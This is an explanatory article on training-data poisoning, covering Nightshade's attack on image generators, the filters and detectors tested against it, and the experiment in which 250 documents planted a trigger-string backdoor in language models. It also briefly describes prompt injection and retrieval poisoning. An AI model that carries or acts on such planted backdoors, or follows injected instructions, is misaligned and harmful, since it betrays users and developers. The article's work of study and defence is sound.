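# Prompt-specific training data poisoning and how to test an ingestion pipeline for it

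## What prompt-specific poisoning is and where it enters the training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. An attacker adds or alters examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer never intended. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the practice to a 2006 attack on software that generated detection signatures for computer worms.

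In prompt-specific poisoning, training data is altered so that the model misbehaves on chosen prompts and works normally on the rest. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) named the attack in work on image generators, where a poisoned model might draw a cat when the user asks for a dog. Language models can be poisoned in the same way, and the chosen prompts may contain a company's name, a political subject, or a string of characters that nobody types by accident.

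### How a model learns an association

A training example is a single item of training data, such as a web page or a question with its answer for a language model, or a picture with its caption for an image generator. Training goes through the examples in batches and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the numbers (the weights) that determine the model's output. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and each adjustment raises the probability of the token that actually followed. A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, receives a caption and a picture covered in noise, and each adjustment improves its estimate of what is under the noise. It learns to link the word "dog" to the animal from a large number of dog pictures whose captions contain the word.

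This procedure doesn't check whether an example is correct. A picture of a cat captioned "a dog in the snow" changes the weights just as a correct pair would, but in a different direction. The pair is a poison sample if someone planted it to change how the model later behaves. When examples disagree, their effects partly cancel. A language model that has fitted its data well gives each continuation roughly the probability with which it followed similar text in training. A planted claim therefore competes with any other training text on the same subject, though sometimes there is none.

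Most language models are trained in two phases. The first is a long run on a very large collection of text, which produces the base model. The second, post-training, uses much less text, chosen more carefully, to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning attacks on both phases, since developers may also collect post-training instructions and ratings from many outside contributors. Image generators are similarly exposed. Shan and colleagues point out that companies often keep training an existing model on newly collected pictures because starting over is expensive.

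### From the web to the training set

An ingestion pipeline turns raw material into a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, reproduced one for web text, using the filters behind an open corpus called Dolma 3. A crawler, such as Common Crawl's, fetches pages from sites that don't block it and stores their HTML. Text extraction converts the HTML to plain text and removes menus, boilerplate and anything else outside the main content. Rule-based filters then drop documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, or have unusual word lengths, many symbols or much repetition. A language filter keeps text that a small classifier rates as English with a probability above 0.65. A quality classifier then scores the remaining documents, which must pass a threshold set separately for each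 topic. Deduplication removes copies. Some developers also use a language model to rephrase the documents before training.

Apart from the blocklist, these stages mostly check the form of a text. None of them compares its claims with a reference work or checks who posted it. They still discard a lot of text, so a page that a crawler has fetched may not reach a training set. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) gives a small example involving Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. Common Crawl captured 53 pages of one such maze in 2025, and a search of FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, found one of them. The survival rate is the share of planted items still present after a given stage of the pipeline.

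For image generators the pipeline is shorter. The crawler collects pictures together with their ALT text, the description that a browser shows when an image fails to load. Shan and colleagues put these datasets at 500 million to 5 billion pairs, and describe little curation beyond an automated model that discards pairs whose caption is insufficient or does not fit the picture. Some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses and leave each developer to download the files. Vassilev and colleagues warn that an attacker may then be able to buy some of the listed domains and put other content there. They describe a check in which the publisher issues a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each file so that the developer can verify the download.

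This layout determines what an outsider can do. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker with only an ordinary user's access to the web, who can publish pages or post comments and can first run the text through publicly released filtering software. The attacker can't choose which pages the crawler visits or alter the training code, the assembled data or the weights. Shan and colleagues make much the same assumptions, but their attacker can also use a freely available image model to prepare the pictures. The attacker can't be sure that any one planted item will enter the training data.

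Insiders and suppliers of ready-made models can also alter the training procedure itself. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this model poisoning and reserves "data poisoning" for cases in which the developer runs an untampered procedure on tampered data.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

Planted text can also mislead an unpoisoned model. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in the model's input while it is in use, either by typing them or by hiding them in a web page or e-mail that the model reads for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

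Tampering with retrieved documents is a related problem. Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt before the model answers. A false document in the collection can then produce a false answer even if the model itself was not poisoned. Only the few documents retrieved for a given question affect the answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which presents a detector for such false documents, notes that planting more of them elsewhere in the collection need not change what the detector examines.

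Retrieval poisoning is easier to undo than training poisoning. After somebody deletes the planted page, a retrieval system recovers once it stops fetching the page, but a model that trained on the page keeps what it learned until the developer retrains the model. The developer may not know which of several billion documents caused the problem.

### What poisoners try to achieve

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything, which Vassilev and colleagues call availability poisoning. In one early example, attackers added messages to a spam filter's training data that were marked as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. Vassilev and colleagues observe that routine performance measurements usually reveal this kind of attack because performance falls so far.

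Poisoning that changes a model's answers only on an ordinary word or subject is hard to notice. The model may draw cats for "dog", or recommend one manufacturer over its rival, but it performs as before on everything else, so its average score over thousands of test questions barely changes. The attacker doesn't need to do anything once the model is in service, because users supply the word themselves. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of this attack, in which the errors fall on a naturally occurring group of inputs. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places such attacks between general degradation and attacks on a few inputs picked in advance.

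A behaviour tied to a rare string appears only when that string is in the prompt. Fendley and colleagues report that early attacks on language models used tokens such as "cf". Someone has to put the string in the prompt, so Vassilev and colleagues class these attacks as needing control over both the training data and the later input. Ordinary users never see the behaviour, and neither does a tester who does not know the string.

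The trigger is the word, string, subject or style in a prompt that activates the misbehaviour, and the planted behaviour is what the poisoned model then does. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present. Some authors use these terms more strictly than others. Shan and colleagues distinguish their attack from backdoors and say that it needs no trigger, because nobody adds a special pattern to the prompt. In the broad sense, "dog" is the trigger and producing a cat is the planted behaviour. Using the terms this way lets the same measures apply to both kinds of attack.

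### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Fendley and colleagues write it as an average:

attack success rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of triggered test prompts, and F is 1 if the planted behaviour appears and 0 if it does not. F can also take values in between for behaviours that vary in degree, such as how insulting an answer is.

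The attack success rate should be compared with the rate for a clean control, a model trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poisoned model recommends the attacker's favoured brand on 60 of 200 prompts and the control does so on 50. The attack success rate is 30%, but the poison accounts for only five percentage points of it. If the attacker's target output is a rare string, the control's rate should be close to zero, so the comparison matters much less.

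The poison rate is the share of training samples that are poisoned, and it depends on the unit counted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. In a hypothetical corpus of 100 million documents and 100 billion tokens, the poison rate would be 0.00025% by documents but 0.00042% by tokens. Graf and colleagues count tokens in their training experiments and Shan and colleagues count image-caption pairs, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

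### Overall share and local share

Poisoned examples can be a tiny share of the training set but a large share of the examples relevant to the targeted prompt. In a hypothetical training set of 1,000,000 examples, 2,000 are about one make of kettle. An attacker adds 100 more examples about the kettle, each containing a string that occurs nowhere else in the set.

| Compared with | Clean examples | Planted examples | Poison share |
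|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set | 1,000,000 | 100 | about 0.01% |
| Examples about the kettle | 2,000 | 100 | about 5% |
| Examples with the string | 0 | 100 | 100% |

The overall share determines how likely a reviewer is to come across the poison. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen examples has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing at least one planted item. What the model learns about the kettle depends far more on the local share, which is the proportion of poison among the examples relevant to the prompt.

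If the collection grows tenfold while the attacker's contribution stays at 100, the attacker's share falls to 0.001% overall and about 0.5% of the material on the kettle, but remains 100% of the material containing the string. An attack on an ordinary subject therefore gets harder as clean material on that subject accumulates, but an attack through a unique string may not. This difference helps explain most of the experimental results on poisoning.

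Filtering can also raise the planted share of examples on a topic. Suppose the pipeline keeps 10% of the ordinary kettle examples and 40% of the planted ones, leaving 200 ordinary examples and 40 planted. The planted share of kettle examples rises from about 5% to about 17%, even though the filters removed most of the planted examples.

A similar gap between the two shares appears in measurements on retrieved documents. *ImportSnare* (2025) describes an attack that planted doctored documentation in a collection used by programming assistants. Attack success began to rise once the planted items exceeded 3% of the documents on the targeted software package, which was 0.01% of the whole collection. The attack involved no training, so the result does not measure how much poisoned data a training set can tolerate.

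A high local share does not guarantee success either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a rare-string trigger, which faces little or no competition from clean data. With 50,000 planted documents, making up 0.01% of a 100-billion-token corpus, the trigger worked on 0.8% of prompts after post-training, even on a measure that allowed the model 32 attempts at each. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus, it worked on 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gap is wide and suggests that some behaviours take many more examples to learn than others.

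Another exception comes from fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on an existing model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that, with the number of poison samples held at 600, adding clean examples of the same kind made the planted trait stronger. In other runs, the model picked up the trait from 5,000 examples about bird names, 200 of them poisoned. When general instruction data replaced the clean bird examples, the model almost never picked up the trait, even though there were then presumably no clean examples about birds to counteract the poison. The trait was a persona, a whole manner of answering, and a single false fact may well behave differently.

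## Nightshade: changing what an image generator draws for one word

Large image generators looked safe from poisoning because earlier attacks on machine-learning models typically needed poison samples approaching 20% of the training set, and no outsider can supply a fifth of several hundred million pictures. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago argued that the share of the whole set was the wrong measure. In their 2023 paper, revised in 2024, they tested Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest model in a widely used family of openly released generators, and controlled what it drew for one prompt with fewer than 100 poison samples.

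When a poisoned model draws a cat when prompted for a dog, "dog" is the target concept and "cat" is the destination concept.

### How few pictures show any one thing

Shan and colleagues first measured how often individual concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million image-caption pairs used to train Stable Diffusion. They treated nouns as concepts and counted the pairs whose captions mentioned each one. Over 92% of the concepts each appeared in under 0.04% of the pairs, or fewer than 240,000. They call this concept sparsity, and they found much the same pattern when they also counted captions with closely related words.

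An attacker would still struggle to outweigh 240,000 pictures, but that is the upper limit for words in the 92%, and many have far fewer. The number of clean examples also drops when a developer continues training an existing model on new pictures. In a batch of 100,000 pairs, a word that appears in 0.04% of captions has only about 40 clean examples.

### The simple attack: wrong captions

The simplest poison sample is an ordinary picture of the destination concept with a caption that names the target. Shan and colleagues tested such samples on a diffusion model they trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. They attacked 121 concepts, which had an average of 2,260 related clean examples each in the training set.

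With 500 poison samples, human raters judged the attack successful on 82% of the generated images. A classifier that used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, labeled 77% as successful.

Those 500 samples made up about 0.05% of the training set but 18% of the examples related to the target. The old figure of nearly 20% is therefore roughly right for this attack if we count only the relevant examples.

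The researchers also attacked models that had already been trained on nearly a million related pictures per concept, on average. After further training on 100,000 new image-text pairs plus 750 poison samples, the attack succeeded about 85% of the time. The earlier pictures offered limited protection because they were no longer in the training data, so the new examples could overwrite what the model had learned from them.

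However, wrong captions are easy to spot. A reviewer will notice a picture of a cat captioned "dog", and software that compares pictures with their captions will detect the mismatch.

### The optimised attack

Nightshade, the optimised version, makes each poison sample look correct to a person. For example, the picture shows a dog and the caption describes a dog, but the generator learns from the picture as if it showed a cat.

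This is possible because image generators like Stable Diffusion first convert a picture into a much smaller set of numbers, its features, and learn from those. Two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different features.

The attacker starts with a real picture of the target concept, x, and generates a picture of the destination concept, xₐ. The next step is to search for a small change to the first picture, δ, that brings its features as close as possible to those of the second:

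minimise D(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)), subject to |δ| ≤ p

F is the part of the generator that computes features, and D is the distance between two sets of features. The limit p caps the visible change, as scored by a measure that roughly matches human judgements of how similar two pictures look. A higher limit lets the features move further but leaves more visible traces.

Nightshade also needs fewer samples than the simple attack because its samples all move the model's weights in the same direction. Clean pictures of dogs show different breeds and poses, often with people or furniture, and their captions may mention the dog only in passing. Each picture therefore moves the weights in a slightly different direction, and much of that movement cancels out. Shan and colleagues avoided this by choosing poison captions that were clearly about the target and generating plain, typical pictures of the destination.

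Suppose, with invented numbers, that an average clean picture moves the relevant weights 0.1 units towards "dog" after the irrelevant movements have cancelled. If each poison sample moves them one unit towards "cat", 50 poison samples balance 500 clean pictures. A poison sample also causes a larger correction than a clean picture, because a model that already draws dogs well makes only small errors on clean dog pictures but a large error on a poison sample.

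### How well it worked

Nightshade reached a success rate of 70–80% with 50 poison samples. When Shan and colleagues increased the amount of clean data, the number of poison samples needed rose in proportion. On average, the attack succeeded once poison samples equaled about 2% of the clean examples related to the target.

For a concept with 2,260 related examples, 2% is about 45 pictures. For one with 240,000, it is 4,800. One person could prepare that many, but getting them all into a training set would be much harder than placing 50. In the tests on existing models, the poison arrived in a new batch of 100,000 pairs, where an uncommon word has few clean examples. The result with 50 samples is sometimes described as 50 pictures against billions, which is misleading for this reason.

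The attack also worked when the prompt placed the target in an unusual setting or asked for a particular artistic style. It still worked when the attacker prepared the pictures with a different model from the developer's, with a success rate of at least 72% across the four models in the study.

That last result may not extend to newer generators. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied a different attack in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*. They write that perturbations of this kind are likely to have little effect on models other than the one the attacker computed them for. Four of the six authors had also worked on Nightshade. The four models of 2023 are a small sample, so a developer shouldn't assume either that Nightshade images will work on a new generator or that they will fail.

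### Spread to related words

An attack on "dog" also damages "puppy" and "wolf". A generator represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. Training that changes what the generator draws for one list also changes what it draws for similar lists.

Shan and colleagues measured the distance between the attacked word and 2,000 concepts, including the word itself, and recorded how often the attack on Stable Diffusion XL succeeded at each distance.

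| Distance from the attacked word | Concepts at that distance | Success with 100 poison samples | Success with 300 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The attack damaged images for the words nearest the target almost as much as images for the target itself, but it hardly changed images for the great majority of words. The damage can spread to prompts that share no word with the target. After an attack on "fantasy art", the model also failed on prompts for a dragon and for a painting by Michael Whelan, a fantasy illustrator.

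Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, found a similar spread when they trained Stable Diffusion 2 to produce hateful memes in response to "a photo of a cat". Five poison samples were enough for one of the four memes they tested, and 20 were enough for all four.

These numbers are not directly comparable with Nightshade's, which are far higher, because Wu, Yu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the last round of training, such as a supplier who uploads a ready-made model. In that round, the model went through the poison samples 40 times and saw no other data, so no clean pictures of cats weakened their effect. The result therefore applies to teams that download models. It can't be used to estimate how many pictures an outsider would need to plant in a large collection.

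The poisoned model also drew the memes when asked for a dog, and even for an aeroplane or a truck. To explain this, Wu, Yu and colleagues generated 100 pictures of each concept with the original model, then used an image-recognition model to measure how similar each set was to the pictures of the attacked concept. The poison had more effect on concepts whose pictures were more similar to those of the attacked one. Cats and trucks had a similarity of about 60% by this measure, so the model treated them as less distinct than a person would.

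### Why the spread helps a tester

A tester usually doesn't know which word an attacker chose, and 100 words picked at random from 2,000 have a 5% chance of including it. But the poison also affects other words. When Shan and colleagues used 100 poison samples, the attack succeeded at least 69% of the time on 19 words, including the target. The tester's 100 words have about a 62% chance of including at least one of those 19. With 300 poison samples, the attack succeeded at least 55% of the time on 71 words, which raises the chance to about 97%.

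A tester can improve on random selection by spreading the choices evenly across subjects. A few pictures per word should be enough to detect success rates this high. The tester should also run the same prompts on a clean control model.

Overall measures of image quality can also reveal the damage. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every picture into features, and the evaluator calculates the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set. The covariance describes how the features vary together. The distance is then:

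FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two sets with the same mean and covariance have a distance of zero, and a larger distance means the generated pictures look less like the real ones.

In Wu, Yu and colleagues' experiment, 20 poison samples of the most effective meme raised the FID from 40.4 to 91.9. The test used 2,000 ordinary captions, hardly any of which an attacker would have targeted, so the rise came mostly from damage to other prompts. Anyone running a routine quality check would have seen the increase.

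An attacker can reduce this damage. Wu, Yu and colleagues also built a version of their attack that preserved the model's normal response to similar concepts. Its FID was only 49.4, though the attack on the target became slightly weaker. Normal results for neighbouring words therefore don't rule out poisoning. However, the attacker in this case controlled the training, and an outsider would find the same adjustment harder to make.

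### Many attacks at once

Nightshade did more general damage when several attackers chose different words. Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in one model, and its FID worsened from 15.0 to 39.6. AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017, scored 35.5 on their test. FID depends on the number of pictures and the choice of real images, so these scores can't be compared with those of Wu, Yu and colleagues.

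The damaged model performed poorly even on prompts that nobody had attacked. Each attack affects a group of related words, and the groups from 250 attacks overlap and cover much of the vocabulary. Thousands of artists who each protect their own pictures could have this effect without coordinating, if enough of those pictures reached the same training set.

### Filters that Shan and colleagues tested

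The researchers then took the developer's role and tried to remove 300 Nightshade samples per attacked concept. They assumed the developer knew how the attack worked and had the model the attacker used.

The first filter ran each example through a clean model and discarded those with the largest errors, since poison samples produce large errors. It caught fewer than half of the poison samples, because web data contains many odd pictures and vague captions that also produce large errors. Discarding those can also hurt the model, since unusual examples help it handle unusual requests.

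Counting how often each concept appears didn't work well either. A sudden rise in pictures of one thing might indicate an attack, but the counts also vary without one. When Shan and colleagues drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from the same collection, roughly a fifth of the concepts differed in frequency by more than 30%. Adding 300 poison samples to 2,260 related clean ones is an increase of only 13%. Real collections vary even more than random samples, because news and fashion change what people post.

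Another filter used an alignment model such as CLIP to check whether each picture matched its caption. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of clean pairs, it caught 89% of the mislabelled samples from the simple attack but only 47% of the Nightshade samples. An alignment model computes features differently from the generator, and for a different purpose, so a change that makes the generator process a picture of a dog as a cat has much less effect on the alignment model. The researchers suggested that an alignment model built to respond to the same features as the generator might work better, but they didn't test one.

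Finally, they replaced all the original captions with ones generated by a captioning model. This removes the attacker's text, but the model still captions a Nightshade picture of a dog as a dog, which restores the pairing the attacker wanted. The attack success rate fell by only a few percentage points.

### What a 10% false-positive rate means in practice

The value of a filter that catches 47% of the poison also depends on how rare the poison is. Suppose a batch contains 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poison samples, and the alignment filter performs as it did in the tests.

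| | Mislabelled samples | Nightshade samples |
|---|---|---|
| Poison caught | 267 | 141 |
| Poison left in the data | 33 | 159 |
| Clean pairs flagged by mistake | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of flagged pairs that are poison | 2.6% | 1.4% |

For Nightshade, about 70 of every 71 flagged pairs are false alarms. A reviewer who needs ten seconds per picture would take about 28 hours to check the 10,141 flagged pairs. That is feasible for one batch, but in a collection of 600 million pairs, checking the false alarms alone would take one person more than 80 working years. The reviewer would probably also miss the Nightshade samples, since they look like ordinary pictures with correct captions.

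A developer could discard everything the filter flags without reviewing it. This would remove a tenth of the clean data but stop the simple attack, because the 33 mislabelled samples left are far fewer than the several hundred that attack needs. It would not stop Nightshade, because the 159 poison samples left are about three times the number that gave a success rate of 70–80%. If the target had 2,260 related clean examples and the filter removed a tenth of them, the remaining poison would still equal about 8% of the clean examples left, well above the 2% that usually sufficed.

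### New captions have become standard

Since 2023, developers have been training image generators on captions written by vision-language models, which take a picture as input and produce text. This change matters for both attacks. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues examined the documentation of 13 image generators and found usable information on training data for ten. Of those ten, every model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 (2023) had learned from such captions. Developers made the change because ALT text from web pages is often poor.

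Recaptioning images stops the simple attack. If someone posts a picture of a cat with the caption "dog", the captioning model replaces the caption with "cat". Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade samples still get through this stage.

The change also lets attackers target the captioning model. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues altered pictures so that captioning models described something else. For example, a model might caption a picture of a statue as a cat, and the pipeline itself would then produce the mislabelled pair. Their attack succeeded more than 70% of the time against each of the three open captioning models they tested. Image generators trained on the resulting pairs produced the wrong image for 94–99% of the targeted prompts. Versions of the attack aimed at commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft succeeded more than 73% of the time.

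Simple changes to each picture before captioning disrupted most of these attacks, although the researchers could adapt the attack to withstand basic changes. Cleaning each picture with a diffusion model worked better but led to poorer captions, and it takes a lot of computing for a collection of millions of pictures. A developer could instead compare captions from two unrelated models and set aside pictures on which they disagree. That would probably make the attack harder, but legitimate disagreements would produce false alarms, and the calculation above applies to them too.

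### LightShed and the state of detection

The best published results against Nightshade come from a detector that looks for the alteration itself. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the detector identified 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones.

The researchers could build their model because the Nightshade tool is public, so anyone can run it on a picture and compare the result with the original. According to Fast Company Middle East, they trained the model on clean and poisoned versions of the same images. Foerster explained that the alteration looks different in each image but comes from the same process.

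*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how the LightShed detector works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version, learns to reproduce only the alteration made to a picture. LightShed then calculates the output's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are. A clean picture should give an almost empty output with low entropy, so entropy above a threshold indicates poison. To clean a poisoned picture, LightShed subtracts the estimated alteration from it.

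Martin and colleagues wanted to know why such small changes are so easy to detect. They altered each of nine pictures in three ways, with Nightshade, with Glaze, and with both. Glaze is an earlier tool from the same Chicago group that hides an artist's style. In LightShed's internal features, the versions of a picture stayed close together, but the altered ones formed recognisable subgroups. The alterations followed the shapes and edges of the picture instead of resembling random noise, and using both tools made the pattern easier to detect. The sample is very small and the internal analysis covers only one detector, so this is more a plausible explanation than a general rule.

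LightShed greatly changes the base-rate calculation. It should miss fewer than one of the 300 poison samples in the batch. The number of false alarms is less certain, because a limited test can't show that the false-positive rate is exactly zero. If a detector flags none of 1,000 clean test pictures, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. That would mean up to 300 false alarms in a batch of 100,000, which is manageable, but up to 1.8 million in a collection of 600 million.

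False alarms also do less harm if the developer cleans the flagged pictures instead of discarding them. The estimated alteration for a clean picture should be close to zero, so subtracting it barely changes the picture.

As of 2026, LightShed gives developers a good published method for finding pictures altered by the public version of Nightshade. It may not work against an attacker who writes a new tool. Foerster and colleagues report that one LightShed model can recognise several kinds of alteration, but they built it with examples from widely available tools, and a private tool would provide none. LightShed also cannot detect wrong captions on unaltered pictures, so a pipeline still needs a separate check for those.

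### Removing the alteration without detecting it

A developer can also process every picture the same way, poisoned or not. Most of the evidence for this approach concerns Glaze, which has a different aim from Nightshade but relies on similar small changes.

One method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a picture, then removes it with a model that enlarges and restores images. This also removes much of the protective alteration. Martin and colleagues note that flat, smoothly coloured pictures are easier to clean than heavily textured ones, where the alteration is harder to separate from the content.

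The Glaze team responded with new versions. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) describes a test of version 2.0, at its highest protection setting, on the work of one cartoon artist. The new version left more visible marks but gave no better protection against noisy upscaling. The team later released version 2.1. According to *GLEAN* (2024), the team claimed that this version was more resistant to attacks that add noise or remove information.

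Developers have an advantage because they can apply newer cleaning methods to copies of a picture they have already downloaded, which the artist can no longer alter. But processing hundreds of millions of pictures costs money and may remove fine detail that the generator should learn. A cleaning method's success against Glaze also doesn't show that it would stop Nightshade, so a team that relies on it should measure the effect on its own data.

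### The case for protective use

Shan and colleagues proposed Nightshade as a defence for people whose pictures end up in training sets against their wishes. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore the request. The team says it aims to make unlicensed data more expensive to use, so that paying artists for licences becomes a realistic alternative (quoted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art Into Poison for Generative AI Image Engines*, 2024). Ben Zhao, one of the group's leaders, said in the University of Chicago's *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy with Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng* that the tool was meant to give copyright "a little bit of teeth". Some website owners use text-poisoning tools for similar reasons.

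Many artists wanted a tool like Nightshade. LightShed's project page says Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times combined, but that figure doesn't measure how many altered pictures have entered a training set or affected a commercial model.

Some critics compare the tool to illegal hacking, Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*. One weakness of the comparison is that the artist alters only their own work and doesn't break into anyone's computer. A developer who never copies the picture suffers no harm. But the tool may affect people who had no part in the dispute, including users of the model and developers who collected a picture without knowing that its owner objected. The method works just as well for someone who wants to sabotage a competitor or attach an offensive image to a harmless word.

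LightShed weakens Nightshade's protection. Foerster, one of its developers, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade still risk having their work used for training without their consent. The developers say they want to encourage better protection and did not intend to attack artists. They share the code only on request and for research.

A developer who detects an altered picture can keep the poison out of the model by discarding the picture, or by removing the alteration and training on the cleaned version. Only discarding it gives the artist what they wanted, which is to keep the picture out of the training set. A team that finds Nightshade in its data can reasonably take it as a sign that the owner objects to training, and discarding the picture respects that objection and loses the developer very little.

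## The 250-document experiment: a rare phrase in language-model training

With Nightshade, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew with the number of clean pictures of the same thing, to about 2% of that number. Earlier research on language models had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the whole training set. At 0.1%, a figure from earlier experiments, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of planted text.

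In October 2025, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in both a small model and one more than 20 times its size, even though the larger model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

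### Seventy-two models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that an influential 2022 study recommended for making the best use of a computing budget. The totals ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the recommended amount, to test the effect of more data on a model of the same size.

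Each poison document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with a rare trigger string, and ended with several hundred random tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random positions. The experiment tested these three amounts of poison on eight combinations of model size and data, with three runs of each from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

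Anthropic says the team chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure in a base model, unlike many other behaviours. For example, whether a trigger overrides a model's refusals can be tested only after post-training has taught the model to refuse, because a base model will often continue a harmful text with or without the trigger.

### Perplexity as a measure of gibberish

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on:

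perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

If the model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Perplexity is low for fluent text and very high for a string of random tokens.

Souly and colleagues took 300 excerpts of clean text and had each model continue them with and without the trigger added to the end of the excerpt. They subtracted the average perplexity of the normal continuations from that of the triggered ones. A difference above 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. The normal continuations had a perplexity of about 25 to 50 in the smallest model and under 30 in the two largest.

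An odd string might confuse any model, so in principle this test needs a control model trained without poison. The models trained on 100 poison samples are close to that. They did not produce gibberish when given the same string, so the string alone can't explain the effect.

Perplexity is a poor measure of most other planted behaviours. A model that recommends one brand, or switches to fluent German, still writes predictable text, so a tester has to count how often the behaviour appears. Even with this backdoor, perplexity stays normal when the trigger is absent, so a routine quality check would miss it.

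### Results with 100, 250 and 500 documents

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poison documents, but none learned it from 100. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others. With 500 poison documents, the smallest model's increase was similar to the others', and the increases for all four sizes were between about 355 and 460.

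With 500 documents, perplexity began to climb after 20–25% of training, when the models had read 100 to 125 poison samples. With 250 documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to change at about 45% of training, the two largest at 55–60%, and the smallest at about 75%, which corresponds to between 110 and 190 poison samples. Since the models started to respond after roughly 100 to 200 samples in both cases, the runs with 100 documents probably ended just before the models would have responded, so they don't show that 100 is a safe amount.

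### The same count as a shrinking share

The 250 poison samples contained 420,000 tokens in total, and their share of the training set depends on how much clean text surrounds them.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poison samples |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, half the usual data | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
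| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of 43 from the top row to the bottom, and the attack worked in every row. The failed runs are even clearer evidence that the share alone doesn't determine whether the attack works. In the 6-billion-token set, 100 poison samples made up 0.0028% of the tokens and had no effect, while in the 260-billion-token set, 250 samples succeeded at about a seventeenth of that share.

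Reading random samples would not help much at these rates. If the documents in the largest set averaged 1,000 tokens, someone who read 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one poisoned document.

A weakness of the main comparison is that model size and training data increased together. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could hide some dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. Additional runs address this by keeping model size fixed and training on half and double the data. The backdoor appeared after a similar number of poison samples in each case, but these runs cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller models.

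### Mixing and placing the poison

To see whether the result held for behaviours other than producing gibberish, the researchers used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved during training. They resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger.

Souly and colleagues varied the proportion of poison in each poisoned batch and how often those batches appeared. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poison samples the model had seen, and the amount of clean text in between made little difference. However, the model needed more poison samples when each poisoned batch contained a higher proportion of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of weight updates on poisoned data, and each batch produces only one update, however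 many poison samples it contains. They left testing this to later work.

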